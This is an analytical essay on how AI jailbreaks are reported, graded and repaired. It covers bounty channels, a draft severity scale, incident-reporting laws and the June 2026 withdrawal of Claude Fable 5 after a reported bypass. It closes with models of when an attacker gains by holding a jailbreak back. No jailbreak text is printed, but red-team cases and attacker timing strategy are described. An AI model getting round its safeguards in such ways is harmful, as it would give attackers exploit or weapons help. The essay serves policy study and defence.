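Under SpaceXAI's bounty rules, reports about model behaviour go to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak there. The message included screenshots of several very harmful replies, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply, and so had no way to know whether anyone had read the report. Staff may have acted on it without saying so, and one unanswered email doesn't show how the company treats every report.

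Google says it declined to run a jailbreak programme because repairs require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng and colleagues' experiments with retrained classifiers partly support this reply, though Google is right that some weaknesses take longer to repair. But slow repairs are a poor reason to refuse reports, because the company needs a report to begin the work.

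Google directs users to the feedback tools in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of them. The thumbs-down button lets a user label a reply as unsafe, but Google does not acknowledge the complaint. The other is a form for legal complaints, where Google asks why the content is unlawful in the user's country and warns that it may take no action. Both tools cover a particular reply and have no place to describe the method that produced it, which an engineer would need.

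They also suggest that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from answering. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". If so, a company may be safer in court by never acknowledging a report. This incentive is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell whether a particular email went unanswered for this reason or because, for example, the safety team was small or disorganised.

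Some finders reject the NDA and publish the jailbreak on X. The provider then learns of it at the same time as everyone who might misuse it.

Anthropic has reduced its dependence on outside finders. In October 2026 its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* announced that the company had met its goal of using an automated system to match or exceed the combined findings of its bounty participants. The comparison used bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Anthropic judged the result itself, and the goal covered only classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Automated searches can shorten the time before a provider learns of a jailbreak, but the provider still can't know from them which jailbreaks outsiders have already found and kept to themselves.

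### Copyright law and the finder

Testing whether a model will produce harmful text usually breaks the provider's terms of use. Many companies promise not to sue security researchers who follow their disclosure rules, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this protection may not cover jailbreaks if the rules exclude them.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law that AACS LA cited in its 2007 takedown letters, might seem to create a further risk. It bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and AI models are at least partly software. The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. In the review that ended in October 2024, petitioners requested an exemption to let researchers bypass protections on generative AI models to study bias and other harmful behaviour.

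The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, rejected it. The Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their online services rather than the ban on circumvention. A company can suspend a researcher's account even if copyright law permits the research, so an exemption would not have solved the problem.

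This reasoning is mildly reassuring for jailbreakers, because it suggests that typing an unusual prompt into a chatbot is mainly a matter for the provider's terms of use, but it did not explicitly protect them. Even if the petition had succeeded, the exemption would have covered only the act of circumvention. The separate ban on distributing circumvention tools, which AACS LA had invoked, would still have applied.

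### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Once a report arrives, the provider has to decide how urgent it is. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes. Two measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

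| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | It is already public |

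The sum of the scores places the jailbreak at one of five levels. The lowest, CJS-0, is for information only, and the other four run from low (CJS-1) to critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, if it is worse when combined with another jailbreak, or if no fix is likely soon.

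Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It became public in December 2021. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic would count it as a major gain for an attacker if a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could. If a jailbroken model did the same thing today, the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell, and the jailbreak would drop to CJS-0.

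A grade can therefore go out of date. A jailbreak becomes less serious on this scale as other models catch up, but more serious if somebody publishes it, because its discoverability score rises. A provider that grades a secret report as low would have to regrade it after a leak.

Adding the scores also means that a public, easy-to-use jailbreak that offers a small gain could score as high as a secret one that helps experts a great deal but takes much more effort. Assessors can raise the level of the secret jailbreak to correct this, but the draft gives them no power to lower the level of the public one.

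### From a grade to a response

Anthropic proposes to use the severity level to decide how fast it responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed its own severity grade. It is also creating a team to watch the main reporting channels at all hours. It has not set a deadline for completing mitigations at any severity level.

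Other groups have proposed different scales. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that the US government make its own assessment. Its scale also considers breadth, danger and how many people can obtain the jailbreak. Another factor is whether the jailbreak lasts for one reply, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out by itself. This matters a good deal for cyberattacks, which often take many steps. The government's responses would range from having the provider patch the jailbreak to cutting off public access to the model.

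Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns against relying on severity alone. US federal agencies used to set deadlines for repairing software largely by CVSS scores. The government has since moved to a method that gives more weight to the circumstances, because a score alone does not show whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected system. The same problem arises with jailbreaks, since one that may do little harm on a shop's customer-service chatbot could do far more on a model that controls the shop's servers.

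Resilient Cyber also doubts that companies should own the scale by which outsiders judge their models. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit, which is developing a broader scale called AIVSS. The author, who helped found AIVSS, acknowledges the bias. The companies have nevertheless continued with their own scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had proposed a CVSS-style system. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes.

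### Deadlines for reports, but not for repairs

AACS LA's licence gave player makers 90 days' notice of a revocation, which delayed the first repair but made its date predictable. No comparable rule sets a deadline for AI providers to finish repairing a jailbreak. The main rules for advanced models set deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Time allowed | Deadline for repairing a jailbreak |
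|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | None |

A working jailbreak is not normally an incident under the first two rules. The EU code covers events such as a death, serious damage to health or the disruption of critical infrastructure. SB 53 covers a similar range, including harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A jailbreak that could help someone build a weapon may therefore go unreported if nobody is known to have used it.

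Even after an incident, the EU code sets no deadline for the repair. The developer sends an initial report, further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Companies' internal rules are likely to follow the same pattern. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for a developer's safety framework that includes deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which vary with severity. METR says the later version, from November 2025, draws mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53.

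The laws can still press a slow provider to act. The EU code expects safeguards to withstand jailbreaking, and the AI Act allows the European Commission to demand measures against a serious risk in a particular case. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them if they break it, so a company that included a repair time in its framework would have to meet it. Anthropic expected a quick classifier repair to take 1 to 10 days but did not commit to that, so taking longer would not by itself break such a promise.

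The US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a clearinghouse where government agencies share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic has agreed to take part and to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. The order probably set no deadline for fixing them. More than three weeks later, CNAS was still asking for a standing process to receive jailbreak reports and decide how to respond. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained that developers alone set the timetable for fixes, and said a future institution might make mandatory deadlines possible.

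When Anthropic reports a flaw in another organisation's software, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives the maintainers 90 days before the company discloses the details. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the limit falls to 30 days for the more serious ones and 45 for the rest, or 7 days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. A maintainer that is making progress can ask for an extension. These deadlines have no legal force, but they work because the maintainer knows that Anthropic will disclose the details whether or not the repair is ready. A jailbreak finder who has signed an NDA cannot put the same pressure on Anthropic.

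There are reasons to treat jailbreaks differently from software flaws. When a software flaw becomes public, users can install a patch or switch off the affected program, but the potential victims of a jailbreak must wait for the provider to fix the model. Publishing a jailbreak can also remain risky after a repair, because a reworded version may still work. These are good reasons to keep a dangerous prompt secret for a long time, but the provider can still disclose how long the repair took.

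### Proposals for a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to handle reports for all the leading developers. It would work in four stages:

1. Accept reports throughout the year, after checking the identity of the people who submit them.
2. Grade each report on a common scale, with help from outside specialists.
3. Notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and agree a limited period of secrecy for the repair.
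4. Help the finder publish afterwards, pay a reward funded by the developers, and release statistics.

The idea comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated software repairs since 1988. A software flaw often affects several companies' products, and once CERT/CC is involved, no single company can keep the flaw secret indefinitely. This approach suits jailbreaks that work on several models, because a private report to one provider might lead to a repair there while leaving the others exposed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, however, can share such information under an existing agreement.

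In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI vulnerabilities into CERT/CC's existing process. Finders can use it without being accepted by a company's bounty programme, but developers don't have to respond. CNAS proposes putting the government in charge instead. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models, would reproduce each jailbreak, try variants on different companies' models and decide when disclosure was safe.

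Any of these bodies would need strong security, because a collection of working jailbreaks for several leading models would be worth stealing.

For each model, the proposed statistics would include the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time taken to fix them. A simple average of repair times could make a slow provider look fast. If a company received ten reports, fixed eight in five days each and left two open for a year, its average for completed repairs would be five days. The clearinghouse would therefore also have to publish the number and age of the open reports. It would also need to retest each repaired jailbreak with new wordings, since a company could otherwise have a jailbreak counted as fixed after blocking only one wording.

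## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

No rule gives AI providers a deadline for repairing a jailbreak, but in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to act within hours. The company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, took it offline for every user on 12 June after Amazon researchers reported a bypass, and brought it back on 1 July with a new classifier. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes the shutdown as the first time the US had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

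### Release and withdrawal

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released the same day to a small group of partners who defend important software and infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Mythos 5 has the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. Only safeguards kept the public from using the same capabilities in Fable 5.

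Testers had tried hard to break those safeguards before the launch. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a private bounty drew 2,000 submissions, none of which was a jailbreak, and that 30 public techniques failed in another test. But Trajectory Labs got the weaker Opus 4.8, running behind Fable's safeguards, to exploit a flaw in Firefox after five days of work. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single replies within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

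| Date (US Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive raises the bypass with the US Treasury Secretary |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by a company source's account |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
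| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon's role puzzled observers because it is a major investor in Anthropic. One unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon declined to discuss the conversations.

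Amazon's report was separate from a bypass that someone using the name Pliny posted publicly in launch week. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports Anthropic's reply that it had found no evidence of anyone getting past its strongest safeguards to produce dangerous content.

The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence before anyone outside the US, or any foreign national inside it, could use either model. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its other models online.

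### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow. The demonstration Anthropic had seen revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which the company said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic later said that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and she thought the government's response was out of proportion to the findings.

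Officials took the jailbreak more seriously. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* repeats a claim that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities, but it gives no example of a result that only Mythos could have produced. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, set out the administration's case on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor.

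Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had produced, while the officials were worried about the abilities behind the safeguards. The company's tests are good evidence of what the bypass produced, even though it ran them itself. They are weaker evidence about the officials' concern, because a technique that exposes easy flaws in one program might expose harder ones in another. The exploit code is also awkward for Anthropic, because the company's first statement did not mention it and its July list of blocked uses puts exploit development among the high-risk uses, not in the safety margin of probably harmless requests.

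Anthropic objected that requiring the recall of any model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. In April, as CNAS notes, the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, and GPT-5.5 was still available in June. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none was as capable as Mythos. That would justify the order only if the bypass could give users access to abilities that GPT-5.5 lacked, and the two sides disagreed about whether it could.

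### Whether Anthropic refused to fix it

Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and officials then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sources close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix the bypass and that officials gave no details in their first call. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release.

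Both accounts could be largely true. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports that Amodei spent three phone calls arguing that the bypass was not a jailbreak that removed the model's guardrails. Officials could easily have heard that as a refusal to act. But Anthropic had no instant repair. In 2025 it had estimated that a quick classifier repair would often take 1 to 10 days, so with 90 minutes' notice, its practical choice was whether to take the model down.

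The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a separate concern that a Chinese-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. On 12 June, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could not have met that condition by training a new classifier.

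### The views of CAISI and CNAS

Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other departments had reviewed the order, and Kessler said none needed to. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing centre. What CAISI had concluded by 12 June remains unclear.

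Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and later agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed. This doesn't prove the order baseless, because strong safeguards can still have a gap, and the endorsement would be stronger evidence if it came directly from CAISI. But it fits badly with the charge of "recklessness" that a senior official made to Fox Business, though that charge was mainly about how Anthropic had responded to the warning.

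Two weeks after the order, CNAS took no side on how severe the bypass was. It described the question as still contested and blamed the lack of a standing process for assessing severity. Its list of possible responses ranges from a patch to a full shutdown and includes wider changes to the safeguards and identity checks on users in between. The public lost access in June about a day after Jassy's call, before anyone had settled how serious the bypass was.

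### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a safety classifier that targets the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but Anthropic says this is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

That figure covers one technique, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts or what range of wordings it is based on. Even at a 1% failure rate, somebody who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But a long run of blocked requests from one account should be easy for Anthropic to notice.

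Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. In Anthropic's own tests, it could find the same flaws and write the same exploit, so an attacker might get much the same result. The repair therefore matters mainly for harder targets, where Fable 5 might succeed and Opus 4.8 would not.

Anthropic acknowledged that the stricter classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but did not say how much more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the model's return, some users complained of tighter limits on coding tasks and blocked answers to basic biology questions.

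### What the 19 days measure

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. That period also included a review of Amazon's evidence, tests by CAISI and negotiations over future releases, so it does not show how long the repair took. Anthropic has not said when it finished the classifier. If the classifier took no more than the 10 days Anthropic had once estimated, at least nine of the 19 days were spent on other things.

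The government's statements also suggest that it wanted more than a patch. In the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, the risk that they would reach the wrong people. Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, mentions a promise to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government evaluators, and computing power for government research. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, returned to selected organisations four days before the controls ended, so the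 talks were evidently also about who could be trusted with the model.

The patch time is hard to measure because Anthropic withdrew the model before repairing it. The bypass stopped working on the night of 12 June, about a day after Jassy's call, because nobody could use Fable 5 at all. The repair took 20 days counting from that call, or at most 22 if Amazon found the bypass on launch day. Either figure is far below the 100 days that AACS LA took to shut out the first processing key, although people could still watch films during those 100 days, while Fable's users could not use the model after it was withdrawn until it returned.

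### A whole model against one player's keys

The revocation of WinDVD's keys in 2007 is the closest AACS counterpart, since it also affected many customers who had done nothing wrong.

| | WinDVD, 2007 | Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped working | One player program, on new discs | The whole model, for every user |
| Public notice | 46 days | Less than five hours after the order |
| What customers could still use | Other players, and usually their old discs | Anthropic's other models |
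| How customers regained access | By installing an update | By waiting for Anthropic and the government |
| What an attacker kept | The ability to open every old disc | Anything already obtained from the model |

Withdrawing the model was more thorough than revoking a key, because it left no older copies of Fable 5 in circulation on which the bypass would still work. It was also much less precise. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and nearly all of them lost it because of a bypass they had never tried to use. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model.

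The order restricted users by nationality, not by whether they had used the bypass. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American who knew the technique could have kept using it, while a French programmer who had never heard of it would have lost access to the model. AACS LA could at least use the leaked keys to choose which player to exclude.

It is uncertain whether the government could do this again. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts about whether export law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology, also covers the use of a model. Kessler nevertheless told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution. Knowing this may lead companies to fix jailbreaks faster, but it may also make them less willing to report jailbreaks to the government. Ben Murphy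 of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with officials.

### Fable's safeguards since July

Anthropic loosened the biology filters in August and the cybersecurity filters at the start of September, when it released Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect the cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session than on Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the safeguards' interventions as a major complaint among developers. One company founder said they were partly why his users wanted to depend less on Claude.

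Better accuracy accounts for only part of the 60%. Anthropic also changed the rules to let people use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, which was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. Requests to write exploits, test a network by breaking into it or search compiled programs for flaws still went to a weaker Opus model. If the 60% is measured against the stricter July filter, some of the improvement also only undid the tightening from the June repair.

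The remaining safeguards still measurably reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. They are the same model, so the safeguards probably explain most of the gap. Anthropic, two outside organisations and an automated attack system tested the new filters. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which does not rule out less serious ones.

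Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, and its safeguards have to restrict a more capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on one cybersecurity benchmark, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 normally go to Opus 4.8, as they did in June, while flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos 5.2 through expanded verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

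Anthropic has also relaxed its rule of keeping Fable traffic for 30 days, which it had introduced partly to find jailbreaks. It is building a system to run automated safety checks on data in customers' own storage. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention, so Anthropic has no stored traffic from them to search if a new jailbreak is discovered.

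## When it pays an attacker to hold a break back

US officials learned of Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 within two days of the model's release. But someone who wants to exploit a break may do better to hold it back, because using it can show the defender what to repair. SlySoft apparently held back an AACS key for later use.

### A model of the contest over discs

In early 2007 Felten and Halderman published a simple model of this choice. It sets the licensing body, acting for the studios, against a single attacker who only wants to cost the studios money. They are fighting over the marginal value of protection, which is the revenue the studios would earn if AACS were unbreakable minus what they would earn if it had no effect. This value could be negative, because AACS also deters honest customers. Felten and Halderman, for instance, could not play their own HD DVDs on their computers because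 AACS rejected the video cards. The model assumes that the value is positive, since otherwise the studios would do better to drop the encryption.

The other assumptions are:

- The studios release discs at a constant rate.
- A disc earns most of its protection value soon after release. The value still to come shrinks exponentially, so that 37% of it is left after a time *L*, the disc's commercial life.
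- The attacker breaks into a new player every *C* days on average, and success is equally likely on any day.
- A broken player lets the attacker destroy whatever protection value remains in every disc already on sale.
- Once the attacker does this, AACS LA can revoke the player at once, so it is useless against later discs.

Under the last two assumptions, the attacker has a reason to wait. The day after a revocation, the attacker has already opened all but a few of the discs on sale, so using a new break then would waste it. The best strategy is to hold any new break until a certain time, the release window, has passed since the last revocation, and then use it on every disc released in the meantime. If the attacker has no break ready when the window ends, the studios keep earning until the attacker finds one.

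Under these rules the studios keep about *C*/(*C* + *L*) of the protection value, where *C* is the average time a new break takes and *L* is a disc's commercial life. If *C* is two weeks and *L* is four, they keep 2/(2 + 4), or one third. If *C* is three weeks and *L* is twelve, they keep 3/(3 + 12), or one fifth. Felten had no good data for either number but expected *C* to be a matter of weeks and *L* a matter of months, which would be bad news for AACS.

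The formula is easiest to understand for an attacker who never waits. A dollar of protected revenue arrives at a random time averaging *L* after the disc's release, and the next break arrives at a random time averaging *C*. The dollar comes first with probability *C*/(*C* + *L*), which is therefore the share the studios keep. An attacker who waits can lower that share, but only to a limited extent. In the first example, even perfectly regular breaks, one every two weeks, would leave the studios with 21% instead of 33%. That is almost as good for the attacker as finding breaks twice as often and using each one immediately, which would leave the studios with 20%.

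### When the licensing body holds back

AACS LA may also have a reason to wait. In a companion post, Halderman described an attacker who has a player's device keys, keeps them secret and posts a few title keys each week. If AACS LA identifies the player and revokes its keys, the attacker has no further reason to hide them and can publish them, which lets people decrypt every old disc. If AACS LA does nothing, the attacker keeps releasing title keys, but most old discs stay protected. AACS LA should therefore tolerate some leaks, and an attacker who realises this will release title keys just slowly enough to avoid a revocation.

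One of Halderman's readers doubted that the threat would matter much, because films earn most of their money in the first days and weeks and the studios care mainly about future releases. This objection is stronger the shorter a disc's commercial life is. In the first AACS round, the dilemma didn't last long, because once the processing key was public, every existing disc could be decrypted and AACS LA had little left to lose by revoking WinDVD's keys.

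### Objections to the disc model

The model counts only the revenue that depends on protection. In a cryptography mailing list discussion that May, Ian G (2007) misread it in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, objecting that it seemed to assume all revenue stops when a crack appears, although DVDs had continued to sell well after CSS failed. One of the blog's readers made the point better, noting that the formula gives studios nothing when breaks are instant, yet studios still seemed to value CSS long after anyone could break it. A public break rarely destroys all of the value of protection, because using a break takes some effort and legal pressure can keep convenient copying programs away from most customers.

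In the same thread, Allen (2007) asked whether the second player in a product line would be much easier to break than the first, which would let an attacker buy several and use them one after another. Finney (2007) replied that this depended on the method, since some attacks might involve unsoldering chips from each machine. If later players are much easier to break, *C* is not constant. It might be months for the first player in a line and days for the next, and an average would not show the difference.

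Another reader suggested that attackers would break several players and keep some breaks in reserve. Felten answered that an attacker following the best strategy would rarely build up a reserve unless they happened to find several breaks in quick succession. The model leaves out a reason SlySoft had to keep one. SlySoft sold a program that customers expected to open new discs, so a gap between breaks would have hurt its business.

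### Adding the time a repair takes

The model also assumes that AACS LA can revoke a player immediately, but the first real revocation took 100 days. Suppose no working break is public for an average time *C*, then somebody publishes one, and it works until a repair arrives after a delay *D*. The share of time without a working public break is then *C*/(*C* + *D*).

The numbers in this table are illustrations, not measurements of any system's actual performance.

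| Average wait for a new public break (*C*) | Repair delay (*D*) | Share of time without a working public break |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 100 days | 12% |
| 100 days | 100 days | 50% |
| 14 days | 10 days | 58% |
| 14 days | 1 day | 93% |
| 7 hours | 10 days | 3% |

The last row combines a one-day repair, the longest that Anthropic expected a quick repair to take, with the seven hours that Davies gives for breaking one well-defended model. If a team that good published every jailbreak it found and started on the next as soon as the provider repaired the last, even repairs this quick would leave the model without a working public break only 23% of the time.

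For discs, a repair delay makes the original result worse. If the attacker uses each break immediately and starts looking for the next only after the repair, the studios keep a fraction *C*/(*C* + *D*) × *C*/(*C* + *L*) of the protection value. The first factor is the share of discs released while no break is working, and the second is the share of their value that those discs earn before the next break opens them. With a search time *C* of two weeks, a repair delay *D* of 14 weeks and a commercial life *L* of four weeks, the studios keep one eighth of one third, or about 4%. The second factor has no counterpart for a deployed model, because a repair to the model is not limited to future copies.

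A slow repair also gives the attacker less reason to hold a break back. If a key will keep decrypting new discs for three months after its first use, the attacker loses little by using it today and has three months to look for a replacement.

### What an early break costs

This matters only if the defender benefits from delay. The best evidence comes from PC games, many of which use the copy-protection system Denuvo. The economist William Volckmann studied 86 Denuvo games sold on the Steam store between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to heise's *Games*. He compared the revenue of games that pirates cracked early with that of games whose protection lasted longer.

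App2Top reports that a game cracked in its release week earned about 20% less in total than it would have with its protection intact. If the crack came six weeks after release, the loss was about 5%, and after twelve weeks it was close to zero.

TechSpot reports Volckmann's finding that popularity, price and genre did not predict how soon a crack would appear, provided that a cracking group was interested in the game at all. The timing was close to random, which makes a simple comparison much more like an experiment than it would be if pirates cracked the most popular games first. The near-random timing also supports the disc model's assumption that breaks arrive unpredictably.

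The figures allow a rough estimate of *L*. A loss that falls from 20% to 5% in six weeks shrinks with a time constant of about 4.3 weeks. At that rate, the loss from a crack at twelve weeks would be a little over 1%, which agrees with Volckmann's result. These figures are for games, but one of the blog's readers made a similar estimate for films in 2007. He guessed that *L* was two or three weeks, because no title had lasted more than five weeks on the Billboard chart of the ten best-selling DVDs. Another reader thought *L* lasted until a film reached television.

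If films age like these games, Felten's guess that *L* would be months was too pessimistic about the studios' position. With a three-week search and a four-week commercial life, studios would keep 43% of the protection value instead of 20%, not counting any repair delay. Volckmann concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo in a game after three months, and some large publishers remove it after the launch period.

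A film earns less each week after release, so an attacker who holds back an AACS break has less revenue left to harm, unless new films keep arriving. A dangerous jailbreak doesn't lose its value in this way, because AI models become more capable and an attacker who waits may be able to do more with it.

### Stealth and persistence

Computer security researchers had already studied a similar choice. Governments stockpile zero-day exploits, which are ways of using software flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Axelrod and Iliev's *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014) models the best moment to use an exploit, given that using it today may prevent its use later. The model distinguishes stealth from persistence. The University Record's *University researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack* defines stealth as an exploit's ability to stay undiscovered when somebody uses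 it, and persistence as its ability to stay undiscovered when nobody does.

An attacker whose exploit has little persistence should use it soon, before someone else finds the flaw and the maker repairs it. If the exploit is persistent, the attacker can wait until the stakes are high. An attacker gives up less by using a stealthy exploit now, because they may be able to use it again. Threatpost reports that Axelrod and Iliev based their benchmark for stealth on an earlier estimate that the average zero-day attack lasts 312 days.

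In the disc model, a break has no stealth, because its first use reveals the player, and perfect persistence, because an unused break works for as long as the attacker keeps it. Real AACS keys are less persistent, since shared sets expire on a schedule even if nobody has leaked them. A jailbreak can also stop working while its finder waits, perhaps because the provider has improved its classifiers for an unrelated reason.

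### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, turns this into a formula. The attacker has one strong jailbreak and can use it now or save it for a more capable model. The chance that it still works halves every *h* months, its half-life. Model capabilities double every *τ* months, and each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. A jailbreak that would bring in $100 now would bring in $200 after one doubling and $300 after two, if it still worked.

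The expected value of waiting Δ months, compared with using the jailbreak now, is

2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*)

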